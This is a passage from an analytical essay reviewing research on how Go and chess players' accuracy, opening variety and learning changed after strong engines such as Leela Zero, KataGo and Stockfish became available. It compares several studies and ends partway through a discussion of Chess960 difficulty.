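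The researchers had no data on who used an engine or how much, and no group of professionals who had never used one, so they compared groups that probably differed in exposure. Players under 27 when Leela came out improved more than older players, by 0.20 to 0.27 points a move. The two groups had followed similar trends before then. Because many older professionals also used engines, this difference probably understates the engines' effect. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan. Google's search interest score for AlphaGo had been 4 in Japan, compared with 100 in China and 92 in South Korea. An expert told the researchers that engines caught on slowly in Japan partly because people there regard Go as an art.

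The strength of the engine seems to have mattered. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after a 2015 release of Crazy Stone, which was much weaker than professionals, but players at every level benefited from the later engines. The gap to the engine shrank by up to 49.3 per cent in the lowest-ranked groups and up to 44.8 per cent among the top tenth, who had little left to learn from other humans.

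Players improved most when two younger professionals faced each other and least when two older ones did. Choi and colleagues see this as further evidence of learning from engines, because a young opponent plays more like an engine. That may be right, but it also means that the gains were largest in the games most likely to follow lines both players had studied, which is where they should be largest on the replacing account. Games between younger players and older opponents are more informative here, because they lead to positions the younger players know less well. The younger players improved in those games too, though by less.

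The gains were also concentrated early in the game. Younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves but 0.050 over the first 180, which implies about 0.02 points a move in moves 31 to 180. A 2021 study by Shin and colleagues covered whole games and found that players improved in their own first 50 moves, roughly the first 100 on the board, but not in their moves 51 to 140.

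Choi and colleagues attribute the pattern to uncertainty. With few stones on the board, players can settle little by reading ahead and used to depend on convention, so they had the most to learn from an engine. In the middle game, they can rely more on reading. Shin and colleagues suggest instead that later positions are too complex and too different from one another for players to carry lessons from game to game. Their explanation is harder to reconcile with the building account, because a general improvement in judgment should carry over to positions that don't repeat.

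However, the measure may understate the later improvement. If players now make fewer errors in the opening, more games will still be close at move 120, and a mistake in a close game reduces the chance of winning more than the same mistake in a lopsided one. A study that measured mistakes in points instead of winning chances could show whether this matters.

### Engines grading players who trained on engines

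Both research groups judged professionals with the kind of engine the professionals had been studying. Players who adopt an engine's preferences will get better scores from that engine whether or not the preferences are correct.

A hypothetical example illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose that in one position out of 20, KataGo rates a worse move three points above the better one, and players who used to choose the better move switch to KataGo's. Their measured average quality rises by 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 points, a quarter of the rise that Shin and colleagues found, even though they are now playing worse.

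Such errors probably don't explain most of the improvement. The engines beat professionals in almost every game on equal terms, so playing more like them should usually help. But winning a game doesn't prove that each of an engine's opening moves was best, because the engine could have made up for a poor opening later.

The match rates that Choi and colleagues report suggest that players also picked up the engine's preferences. Compared with older players, younger ones increased their agreement with the engine's first choice by 3.1 percentage points, but their agreement with any of its top five moves by only 1.8. The 1.3-point difference must come from players choosing the engine's first move where they would previously have chosen its second to fifth. Those moves are often almost as good, so players seem to have adopted the engine's ranking even where the choice made little difference. Part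 of this may be a ceiling effect, because professionals already chose one of the top five moves much of the time and had less room to improve on that measure.

Game results don't depend on an engine's evaluations, but they can't show whether professionals as a whole improved, because every win for one is a loss for another. They can only show whether the players who improved more by the engine's measure also began to win more. Younger players improved more by that measure, and their share of wins against older players rose from 53.1 per cent in 2015–2016 to 58.5 per cent in 2017–2019.

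Some of that change would have happened anyway, as teenagers matured and older players declined. After adjusting for ranking and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimated younger players' gain at 2.4 percentage points and attributed about 19 per cent of it to better opening moves. This is some independent evidence that the engine's measure tracks real strength, but it provides little information about mistakes that opponents have learned from similar engines.

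### Watching AlphaGo and consulting an engine

Shin and colleagues (2021) examined the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017 to find out whether professionals learned from watching an engine or only from consulting one. They used Leela Zero to evaluate 1.36 million moves by South Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. Over a whole game, the average move gave up 3.52 percentage points against the engine's choice, but half of all moves gave up 1.68 or less, so a minority of large mistakes accounted for much of the loss.

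The gap barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory but narrowed clearly once Leela Zero was available. Until then, seeing superhuman moves and discussing them with colleagues had apparently done little to improve the average professional's decisions.

Professionals in military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. While serving, professionals could play in at most one tournament a month and had neither the time nor the hardware to study with an engine. For players outside the forces, most monthly estimates showed no significant change before October 2017 and a significant improvement afterwards. For those in service, only one month in the whole period, April 2018, showed a significant change.

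This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of engines than a simple before-and-after study does. Soldiers practise less, but that was also true before Leela Zero, so it can't easily explain why the two groups diverged afterwards. However, besides lacking the engine, soldiers couldn't learn from their colleagues' discussions of its moves or from the tournament games in which colleagues played them. There were also few such players and they played few games, so a modest improvement among them could have gone unnoticed.

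Choi and colleagues date the change to Leela's release in February 2017, eight months earlier. They estimate that the gain was only about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after that release and then grew steadily. The two findings are compatible, since a study with fewer players could easily have missed the start of the gain.

Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned once they could observe the engine's "reasoning processes", by which they mean what analysis programs display. These displays don't include reasons in the ordinary sense. Unlike AlphaGo's game records, Leela Zero could also supply as many examples as a player wanted and evaluate the player's own mistakes. The timing can't show which of these differences mattered.

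Karlsson doubts that the display of reasoning caused the improvement. From what he had seen in online forums, Go players mostly use the software to find the moves where their winning chances suddenly fall. He suggests that professionals may have improved simply through exposure to engine play, which let them bypass the simplified rules people use to explain moves to each other.

A strong amateur who replied to his essay describes a different way of using an engine. The engine recommends a move that seems to have an obvious refutation, but leaves the refutation out of its continuation. The student plays the refutation, lets the engine respond, and discovers that it fails because of one particular stone, so he knows what to look for next time. The amateur adds that this works only for someone strong enough to judge the engine's answers, and that it may still train pattern recognition more than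 explicit reasoning.

The amateur's student could predict what would happen if that stone were missing, while someone who had only absorbed thousands of engine moves might not. Both would play better tournament moves after October 2017, so their game records would look very similar.

These measurements of quality stop between 2019 and 2021, when professionals had been using public engines for only two to four years. Beheim follows professional games into 2024, but he measures how the mix of opening moves changes from year to year, not move quality. Change in the first two moves spiked in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The burst of novelty that Shin and colleagues found may therefore have been a period of adjustment. Quality could have kept rising afterward, since players can improve within a settled set of openings.

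## Fewer opening patterns in professional Go

Professionals now play better opening moves, but they choose from a much smaller set of patterns in the corners of the board. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) counted which standard patterns players chose in 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The same four researchers graded opening moves with Leela Zero in their other study.

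They defined a pattern as the first eight moves in the corner where the players first fight, and dropped cases in which the players did not alternate moves in that corner. They ignored the other three corners because stones already on the board strongly affect later corner fights. They found such patterns in 52,507 games.

The five patterns that professionals had played most before Leela's release in February 2017 soon fell out of use. Four of the five most popular patterns afterwards had previously been rare. The most popular new pattern rose from almost 0 to 18.7 per cent of play.

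### From 200 patterns to 20

The combined share of the four most popular opening patterns stayed between 8 and 13 per cent for about 15 years, then rose to 37 per cent after engines arrived.

This measure ignores everything below fourth place, so Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It squares the share of every pattern and adds up the results:

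index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If professionals played only two patterns, each in half of all games, the index would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If they played one in 90 per cent of games and the other in 10 per cent, it would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The index is also the chance that two games picked at random contain the same pattern. In professional Go, that chance rose from about one in 200 (0.005) to about one in 20 (0.05).

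Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of patterns, which is the number of equally popular patterns that would produce the same index. This number fell from about 200 to about 20. Professionals still play many more than 20 patterns, but most are rare.

One pattern accounts for much of the change. Squaring its share of 18.7 per cent gives 0.035, or about 70 per cent of the index. Without it, the effective number of patterns is about 44. This figure is rough because the published values are rounded and the pattern and the index may have peaked in different years. But it is still far below 200, so that pattern does not explain the whole change.

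The study has no comparison group of professionals without engines, so its main evidence that engines caused the change is the timing. Neither earlier Go software nor the rise of new star players had moved these measures much in 15 years, but both measures jumped soon after Leela's release.

### How novelty can rise at the same time

Shin and colleagues found that after engines arrived, games departed from all previous records within fewer moves. This can happen even as opening patterns narrow, because their novelty score compares whole boards, while the concentration measures cover a single corner. Eight invented games show how novelty and concentration can rise together. The letters stand for eight-move corner patterns, and the novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first new move.

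| Game | Period | First move not in earlier records | Novelty score | Corner pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before engines | 13 | 47 | A |
| 2 | Before engines | 14 | 46 | B |
| 3 | Before engines | 13 | 47 | C |
| 4 | Before engines | 16 | 44 | D |
| 5 | After engines | 7 | 53 | E |
| 6 | After engines | 6 | 54 | E |
| 7 | After engines | 8 | 52 | E |
| 8 | After engines | 7 | 53 | A |

In the first four games, the players take the four corners in a familiar way and then play a known pattern in one of them, so nothing new happens before move 13. In the last four, they arrange their early stones in previously unrecorded combinations, so the games are new by move 8. They then play a known corner pattern, which is E in three of the four games.

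The average novelty score rises from 46 to 53. The concentration index rises from 0.25 to 0.625 (0.75² + 0.25²), and the effective number of patterns falls from 4 to 1.6.

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale describes a practice game that diverged at move 7 from every game in a database of about 80,000. But through move 36, every move by either player was one he had memorised for that part of the board. He estimates that he makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60 of a typical tournament game.

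The two findings are therefore consistent if professionals now combine corners in more ways but vary less in what they play within a corner.

### How openings spread before engines

Professionals copied each other's openings long before they could copy an engine's. Beheim, Thigpen and Mcelreath (2014), in *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior*, studied Black's first move in 31,137 games from 1956 to 2009. They focused on the 4-4 point, which the Japanese professional Takemiya Masaki began using in a new way in 1968. He opened there in all but six of his 520 recorded games as Black. In the five years after 1968, he won 64 per cent of his games as Black, compared with an average of 61.5 per cent.

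Others followed, and by 1977 Black opened on a 4-4 point in 78 per cent of games. White's usual reply, on the 3-4 point of a neighbouring corner, then fell from nearly 80 per cent of replies to about 30 per cent as players developed alternatives, two of which won consistently more often. The 4-4 opening began to win less often and became less common, but its use reached a second peak of 82 per cent in 1996.

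Beheim and colleagues then tried to predict each player's choice from the previous two years of games. Other professionals' recent choices mattered about as much as the player's own habits. If 60 per cent of recent games had opened on the 4-4 point, an average player's chance of opening there rose from 53 to 59 per cent. If the move had also been winning ten percentage points more often than its main alternative, the chance rose to 61 per cent.

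A high concentration of opening moves is not new and does not by itself show that players have stopped judging for themselves. In the 1970s, players copied a successful move, opponents looked for better replies, and the move then won less often. Opponents have less reason to look for better replies if an engine already rates a pattern as even.

Before engines, professionals did not always choose moves by their results either. Beheim describes a move that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it disappeared from professional play soon afterwards. The professionals who dropped it may have checked his reasons, but one respected player's opinion apparently outweighed the move's decent record, much as an engine's evaluation might today.

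Variety in the earliest moves had also been shrinking before engines arrived. Beheim measured the diversity of the first two moves in his archive of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, using a statistic related to the effective number but giving more weight to rare openings. Diversity reached its lowest point in 2012. It rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived, and a few openings that had disappeared returned, including one in which White answers a 4-4 stone with a 3-3 stone in the opposite corner.

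Beheim connects the long decline to how players are organised. Diversity was higher in the early 1980s, when the records had about half as many professionals and they played in many small communities. Now they belong to a few large ones, where a consensus can spread quickly. That may explain a gradual loss of variety, but it can't easily explain why corner patterns narrowed suddenly after 2017. Engines could have had a similar effect much faster, since players in Seoul, Beijing and Tokyo can all consult the same one.

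The increase in Beheim's measure is compatible with the fall that Choi and colleagues found. The first two moves only claim corners, and engines that learned without human games settled on much the same choices there as people had. Professionals therefore had little to change in those moves, but much more in the ones that follow, where the most popular pattern of the engine years was one that almost nobody had played before.

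### Why the strongest players narrowed most

By 2021 the ten most popular opening patterns made up 66.8 per cent of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues give 2003 figures of 4.02 and 2.48 per cent. Those must be the 2003 shares of patterns that became popular later, because the four favourites at the time already made up at least 8 per cent of play. The increase since 2003 therefore reflects both new patterns replacing old ones and players settling on fewer patterns. The 2021 gap between the two groups is easier to interpret, because their play was about equally concentrated before engines.

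Choi and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call absorptive capacity. Engines don't provide the reasons a pattern is good, so a player needs great skill to work them out and to handle the positions that follow. They add that the best players had more reason to turn to engines because they had no stronger human to learn from.

The strongest players may instead copy more diligently. They play for the most money against opponents who prepare thoroughly, so forgetting a single move in a well-known corner can do serious damage. Small differences also matter more to them. Nate Morse told Lantz that a one-point mistake could almost count as severe at Shin Jin-seo's level. Such a professional might drop a pattern that loses half a point, while a weaker one might keep it because larger mistakes will decide the game anyway.

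How often professionals play each pattern is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Understanding might even make play less concentrated on a few patterns, because a player who knows why a pattern works should also recognise the positions where it doesn't and choose something else there.

The move-quality study by Choi and colleagues gives the absorptive-capacity explanation little support. Gains were slightly larger at the bottom of the rankings than at the top, and one might have expected the top players' moves to improve more if they had understood the new patterns much better. But a benefit that appeared after the first 30 moves would not show up in this study.

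There is also at least one clear case of memorisation by a top player. According to Morse, Shin Jin-seo played a long and difficult corner sequence against KataGo without error in July 2026 because he had memorised KataGo's answers. He may well understand the sequence too.

In records from before engines, Beheim and colleagues found that professionals aged 14 to 18 followed opening trends most closely. Between 20 and about 27, players relied increasingly on their own experience. The under-27s who later improved most with engines were therefore at an age when professionals copied a good deal even before engines, and part of their advantage may come from that habit. Success seems to have made less difference than age. Beheim and colleagues report that players who won more were less sensitive to trends, but their estimate of this effect is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.71, which is compatible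 with no effect. Individuals also differed widely. Lee Sedol, who later complained about players copying engines, was among those whose openings followed the trends most closely, and Takemiya was among those who ignored them.

### Better patterns, or just fewer?

On the most favourable reading, professionals gave up inferior patterns once they could see their flaws. Choi and colleagues found that the new patterns are fairer to both sides than the old ones, because the winning chances change less from move to move. An engine calculated those chances, so the comparison partly assumes that its evaluations are right.

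Older games provide some evidence that engines' preferred moves are mostly improvements. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis of 300 years of human games in which players' moves increasingly matched those of an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero. Most of those players lived before there was any such engine to imitate, so experience was apparently already leading them toward the same moves.

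That explains why professionals dropped bad patterns, but not why they settled on so few good ones. tuesdaybornwhale writes that in the early game there are almost always more than ten moves that engines and strong players rate about equally. If he is right, players could vary their openings widely and lose almost nothing. Small losses do add up, and a player who gives away a fifth of a point on each of his four moves in a pattern loses nearly a point. But some of the narrowing is probably due to convenience, because preparing one pattern thoroughly takes less work than preparing ten, and the engine's first choice is the obvious one to prepare.

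Choi and colleagues regard having fewer opening patterns as a loss. They argue that before engines, professionals chose among many patterns according to their own strategies and preferences, and that they now put the engine's evaluation first, at least early in the game.

They don't discuss one benefit of the narrowing, which is that professionals can detect an engine's error in a popular pattern sooner. The records contain about 2,760 usable games a year on average, so a pattern with 18.7 per cent of play appears in about 500 of them. In the earlier example, an engine wrongly rated a pattern as even and only one opponent in five knew the right plan, so it took about 400 games to tell the error from bad luck. Professionals would play that many games with the popular pattern in less than a year. If 200 patterns shared the games equally, each would appear about 14 times a year, and collecting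 the same evidence would take 29 years.

Because professionals now concentrate on fewer opening patterns, they have a good chance of finding out that a popular one is bad, provided somebody studies the results. This doesn't help them find out that the engine was wrong to reject patterns that used to be popular, since hardly anyone plays those now.

### Breaking off a pattern and thinking later

Professionals may also have begun to vary their play more in other parts of the game. Choi and colleagues found that after engines arrived, professionals spent less of their thinking time on standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare in the same way. This makes sense if they already know the patterns before the game.

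The change in thinking time is weak evidence of more varied or more independent play later in the game. Players have a fixed amount of time, so any time they save in the corners is available later, whether or not they have new ideas. The extra time has not obviously improved play either, since the 2021 study by Shin and colleagues found no gain in the middle game. Middle games have always differed from one another, so neither the novelty score nor a count of patterns could show that they had become more varied. Showing that would require a measure of the kinds of plans players choose.

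Morse's account suggests that some of the variety now comes from when players leave a pattern. He told Lantz that the main lesson from engines was that any pattern has some situation in which a player should stop early and play elsewhere, although people had expected to copy the engines' new patterns. A player can start patterns in several corners, switch between them, and choose the order so that the opponent's standard replies work badly together. Before engines, professionals had to know many long sequences in full, such as the Large Avalanche. Morse thinks that players now have to follow only a few patterns to the end, and that openings depend more on principles than on exact sequences.

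If this is right, the pattern counts exaggerate the narrowing. Suppose Black breaks off after four moves to play in another corner, and White then moves again in the first corner. The moves there no longer alternate, so Choi and colleagues would drop the case. If players broke off patterns more often after 2017, more of the unusual games would have been dropped, and the remaining games would look more uniform. But a pattern that players interrupt and finish 30 moves later could still count as an ordinary one, because the definition ignores moves played elsewhere.

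Morse also says that the best players now learn only "ways to be more creative" from engines and mostly don't apply what they learn from playing engines to their games against people. But he admits that he doesn't know well how top professionals work with engines. His account of breaking off patterns is more useful because a researcher could check it by measuring how often players leave a corner unfinished.

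The pattern counts end in 2021, and the best evidence about later years comes from Beheim. He found that moves 3 to 5, like the first two, changed unusually fast for a short time after AlphaGo and then returned to their earlier pace of change. He also mapped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves and found that games since 2016 slightly extended the existing groups of openings but formed no new ones. By 2024, professionals seem to have stopped revising their openings so quickly. We can't infer from this how many corner patterns they settled on, because the pace of change could be equally slow with 20 in regular use or 200.

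## Chess records and the spread of chess computers

Chess players have trained with machines for longer than Go players have. The first chess computer for home use went on sale in 1977, 40 years before professionals had a strong Go engine. For many years these machines were weaker than the best players, so people used them as practice partners rather than superhuman teachers.

### Chess computers as practice partners

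Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, compared Western European chess players, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with Soviet players, who had to wait until about 1989. No Soviet factory made a competitive model, and a Western embargo kept out devices with microchips. They followed about 20,000 players through more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000. If the machines helped, Western players should have pulled ahead after 1977, and Soviet players should have caught up after 1989.

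The main measure was the Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when a player loses, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. A typical grandmaster is rated about 2500. Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points, which lifts the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 to about 51.6 per cent. The two groups' ratings followed the same trend before 1977 and again after 1989.

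In games between Western and Soviet players, access to chess computers raised the chance of winning by six percentage points. A gain of 11 rating points would normally produce a smaller increase, so either the ratings understate the gain or something else had changed in those games. The evidence from individual moves is weaker, because the average loss per move, compared with Stockfish's best move, fell by about a third of a centipawn (one centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn), which could be due to chance.

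The Soviet Union changed in many other ways after 1989, and its players could travel more freely and meet new opponents. Gaessler and Piezunka therefore looked for effects specific to practising against computers. Early chess computers varied their play little when they had White, so people usually took White when practising against them. Western players' moves improved more with White than with Black, but the difference was not statistically significant.

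Stronger evidence is that the gains went mainly to players weaker than the best machine on sale that year. Players also gained more in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. The benefit was about a quarter smaller in countries where the density of events was one standard deviation higher. Players with access to the machines entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they no longer needed tournaments for practice.

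Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that players who practised against chess computers learned less about exploiting human blunders. Early chess computers played badly by a grandmaster's standards, but they did not lose concentration as people do. An opponent's serious mistake raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to a chess computer and by 29.6 points for players with access. The estimated difference between the groups is only about two standard errors from zero, and players who already win more often have slightly less to gain from a blunder. Players with access still did better overall, even in games with blunders.

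The study measured where players lived, not whether they owned a chess computer, so it probably understates the effect on those who did. Its results fit the building account fairly well, because a player with a practice partner has to answer its moves and judge the resulting positions. But the results are weak evidence about training with an engine that no human can beat and that rates every move.

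### Have the best players become more accurate?

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that the best engines available to players drew level with the top humans between 2002 and 2006. They used Stockfish to rate 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. Half of the moves were by the 20 highest-rated players of each year, the 20 best under 20 and the 20 best over 65, and the other half were by their opponents. The researchers left out the first ten moves of every game, which players at this level mostly know by heart.

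The top 20 played at about the same level until the mid-1990s, improved slowly until the early 2010s and then levelled off. The best juniors improved abruptly around 1999. Bilalić and colleagues found no jump in either group after neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. Accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, and they suggest that shorter time limits and playing from home during the pandemic may explain why.

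*Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) covered a much longer period, using the games of world champions and their opponents. LMU, Sunde's university in Munich, describes the data as 1.6 million moves played between 1890 and 2014. Performance rose throughout the period, most sharply in the 1990s. From 1995 to 2010 the share of moves that matched the engine's choice rose by more than 8 per cent, whereas Bilalić and colleagues found a rise of about 2 per cent among the top 20. The champions' opponents may account for some of the difference, since they were not chosen by rank and could have become stronger as a group.

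Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, has tried to work out players' ratings from their moves alone. In the method that Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, describe, an engine evaluates all the reasonable moves in each position. A statistical model then estimates how small a difference in value the player can detect and how reliably the player avoids poor moves. From these two numbers it predicts the player's average error on a standard set of positions, and a simple formula turns the error into a rating:

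intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected error per move

The error is measured in pawns and scaled so that a mistake counts for less when one side is already well ahead. An expected error of 0.0572 gives a rating of about 2690, and one of 0.0689 gives about 2510. Only about a hundredth of a pawn per move separates a typical grandmaster from a player near the top. Because every player's error is estimated on the same set of positions, the formula partly corrects for some players having had easier games.

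Regan and colleagues used this method to check whether Elo ratings had inflated. If ratings had inflated, a player rated 2600 in the 1970s would have a higher intrinsic rating than one rated 2600 three decades later.

| Official rating | Intrinsic rating, 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

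The earlier players were about 20 points better at the two higher levels and 29 to 47 points worse at the two lower ones. These differences show no general rating inflation, so the growing number of very high ratings mostly reflects better play. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) reports that only two players reached 2700 in the early 1970s, while 35 were rated above it in July 2026. However, the highest rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, dates from May 2014, even though engines have continued to improve since then.

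### Engines, databases and a larger pool of players

Chess players were improving long before they had computers. Regan and colleagues estimate a rating of 1940 for Howard Staunton, the leading player of the 1840s, in his major matches, and 2575 for the final stage of the St Petersburg tournament of 1914. Their figures for single events are noisy. Anatoly Karpov's rating is 2569 for the Linares tournament of 1993 and 2917 for the same tournament a year later, while Garry Kasparov's falls from 2813 to 2481. But the 635-point gap between Staunton and the players of 1914 is too large to be noise.

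In the 1990s, personal computers gave chess players engines and databases of past games, and the internet gave players everywhere access to these games and to opponents. The top 20 players began to improve several years before the best available engine matched their ratings, which suggests that engines were not the only cause. Vladimir Kramnik, who later became world champion, recalls growing up in Russia without a strong computer opponent, a collection of games on disk or an electronic opening book. All of these became available within a few years, so it is hard to tell from game records which one mattered.

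Players also gained experience faster. Strittmatter and colleagues found that players now peak at a younger age, and that this shift is associated with when players were born rather than the years in which they played. They think greater experience could explain it, possibly because digital technology changed education and training. Howard found that record-breaking grandmasters have become younger even though the number of rated games a typical player needs to earn the title has risen, which is also consistent with players gaining experience faster.

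The pool of players has also grown greatly, which would raise the level at the top even if training had not changed. Suppose that skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 Elo points, and the number of players grows from 10,000 to 100,000 while the curve stays the same. The tenth-best player would go from being one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, a difference of about 190 points. The real effect was probably smaller, because many of the new players on the official list are weak players whom the list used to exclude.

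Bilalić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the strength of the best available engine and the accuracy of the top 20 players. This is much less informative than it looks, because engine strength and accuracy both rose over most of the 37 years. Almost anything else that grew in the same period, such as internet use, would also correlate with accuracy.

Memorised moves are a further problem. Regan and colleagues consider the objection that Karpov would have played 50 to 100 points better with modern databases. They reply that they are concerned only with the quality of the moves on the board, whatever their origin. That is reasonable for a rating, but it means that a memorised engine move counts as much as one the player found. Leaving out the first ten moves only partly solves this. If a player has prepared the first 20 moves of a 40-move game, a third of the remaining moves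 still come from memory.

A change in how someone plays may also not show up in accuracy. Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and began to sacrifice pieces or pawns more often for long-term activity. He went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020. Bilalić and colleagues found that his accuracy in those years was among his best but below its peak of 2012 and 2013. If his new style led to more complicated positions, both he and his opponents would have made more errors by the engine's measure, but he could still have benefited.

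### Gradual improvement in chess, a sudden jump in Go

Professional Go players improved quickly once they had strong engines, while the best chess players improved over about 15 years. The way engine strength grew in each game probably explains much of this difference. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the best Go program before AlphaGo was rated about 2000 on a scale where the best human had nearly 4000, and AlphaZero then passed 5000. Go players went from having no engine strong enough to learn from to having one far better than themselves. Chess engines grew stronger year by year. They were already about 200 points better than any human when neural-network engines arrived, and the new engines added fewer than 30 points.

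The records of both games indicate that weak engines teach strong players little. Early chess computers mainly helped players who were weaker than the machines, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement among Go professionals after the release of Crazy Stone. Young players also gained the most in both games. The best chess juniors improved sharply around 1999, and Go professionals under 27 improved more than older ones after 2017.

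The quality of chess play rose for more than a century before engines, whereas the Go estimates are nearly flat from 1950 to 2016. But the Go estimates leave out improvement from one generation to the next, and Strittmatter and colleagues found that birth year mattered in chess. Go play may therefore have improved as chess did, without the improvement appearing in the estimates. To find out, researchers would have to rate the leading Go players of each decade as Regan rated chess players.

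### Who asks an engine for feedback, and what they learn

Neither the elite records nor the Soviet comparison shows who consulted an engine. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, inferred this from games on Lichess, a free chess website where players can have Stockfish review a finished game. The review shows how much each move gained or lost and what the best move would have been. Lichess doesn't record who requested a review, so they used games against computer opponents, where the human player almost certainly requested it. Their data cover 403,010 games and 52,251 people, most of them amateurs, so the results may not hold for professionals, who study for a living.

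The probability that players asked for a review was 21 per cent after a win and 11 per cent after a loss, although they probably have more to learn from their losses. Stronger players were more willing to review their losses.

Riedl and Bogert found that the average effect of feedback on learning was zero after they adjusted for the fact that keen players both review more games and improve faster. Before this adjustment, each loss a player reviewed was associated with a rise of 0.05 points in later accuracy, and each reviewed win with a fall of 0.05 points, on a scale where 100 means playing the engine's choice throughout.

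That adjustment depends on strong assumptions. To separate the effect of feedback from that of motivation, Riedl and Bogert used whether a player had ever tried the review feature and how many games other people had reviewed that day. But a player may discover the feature because he has just become more serious about chess, in which case the first measure partly reflects the motivation it is supposed to remove. The study also followed each person for at most 50 games against computer opponents, so a player who needed a year to absorb the engine's feedback would appear to have learned nothing.

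Even so, the result is a useful warning about before-and-after comparisons, including those in Go, because players who have access to an engine may not learn from it. Riedl and Bogert suspect that many players only replay their wins to confirm that the engine rates their moves highly, and that learning takes deeper reflection, which they could not measure.

The skill gap widened on Lichess, although chess computers had narrowed it in Western Europe. Stronger players gained more from reviewing their games, with an estimated improvement of 0.037 accuracy points per reviewed game for the stronger half and 0.021 for the rest. These estimates do not remove the effect of motivation. The difference is also small, at about a third of a point after 20 reviewed games, while accuracy typically varies by more than six points from game to game.

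The two findings are compatible. In the 1980s, the strongest players had little to gain from chess computers that played worse than they did, so weaker players could catch up. Stockfish is better than everyone on Lichess, and what players gain from it depends more on their own effort and knowledge. Among Go professionals, who all have strong reasons to study, the lowest-ranked gained slightly more than the top tenth.

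Riedl and Bogert also found that engine feedback narrowed the range of openings. They compared the variety of openings played on the site in the 15 days before and after each of 42 software updates. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the 24 updates whose release notes mentioned analysis, and rose by 0.19 after the other 18. It did not change significantly around 100 randomly chosen dates. Players who had received more feedback were slightly more likely to repeat an opening from their previous five games, and this tendency was stronger among better players.

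The loss of variety in chess openings is consistent with the loss of corner patterns in professional Go, but the evidence for it is weaker. The word "analysis" in a release note is a crude sign that people used the engine more, and the 15-day result is barely statistically significant. Riedl and Bogert also accept that some of the lost variety may have been bad openings.

### Preparation with an engine

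Chess players can rely on memory further into a game than Go players can. The first 15 to 20 moves of an elite chess game often follow known analysis (Barthelemy, 2025, *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*). This amounts to 30 to 40 turns, because chess counts a move by each side as one. Go players mostly reuse patterns in separate corners, while chess players can often reach a whole position they have already studied.

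Players memorised openings long before computers, but they had to judge the resulting positions themselves or rely on published analysis. With an engine, a grandmaster can enter an opponent's usual moves, look for an improvement at, say, move 14, and check every sensible reply in an evening. The opponent can do the same, so a good new move may surprise people only once before other players have an answer.

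Players have a reason to avoid the engine's first choice, because the opponent has probably memorised the reply to it. Suppose the engine rates one move at +0.30 pawns for White and another at +0.15. If the second move has only one good reply and that reply is hard to find, it may be the better choice in practice, although it counts as a small error in accuracy. Choosing it takes judgment about what a human opponent will find difficult, which the engine's evaluation does not provide. But the player can make this choice at home with the engine running, so it doesn't show that he could assess the position alone.

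An opponent who has prepared the opening well can play further into the game before he has to think for himself. By 2025 elite players rarely met a truly new problem in the opening, according to The Spectator. If both sides have prepared the same line, they may reach a simple, even position with most of their time left and little chance for either to win.

### Shuffled pieces as a test of judgment

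In 1996, the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed a remedy for memorised openings. In his version of chess, now called Chess960 or Freestyle chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. The two bishops must stand on squares of different colours, the king must stand between the rooks, and Black's arrangement mirrors White's. These rules allow 960 starting positions, including the usual one. To prepare just 20 lines for each, a player would have to memorise 19,200.

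Top players took up the format seriously in 2025, when the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner financed a series of tournaments with Carlsen's backing, as The Week in Chess reported. The international chess federation held a Freestyle world championship in February 2026, and Carlsen, Fabiano Caruana, Vincent Keymer and Nodirbek Abdusattorov reached the semi-finals (FIDE, 2026). All four are also among the best at standard chess, so their strength doesn't come from memorised openings alone. But their results can't show whether engines have improved or weakened their judgment, because their opponents also had to play without prepared openings.

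Accuracy in the first ten moves would be more informative. Preparation helps most at that stage in standard chess and hardly at all in Freestyle, so the same player's drop in accuracy between the two would give a rough measure of how much he relies on memory. The comparison would be unfair if shuffled positions were harder in themselves, and Barthelemy's work suggests that they are not, on average. He measured how hard it is to pick the best move over the second-best with this formula:

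difficulty in bits = log₂(1 + e^(−gap ÷ 10))

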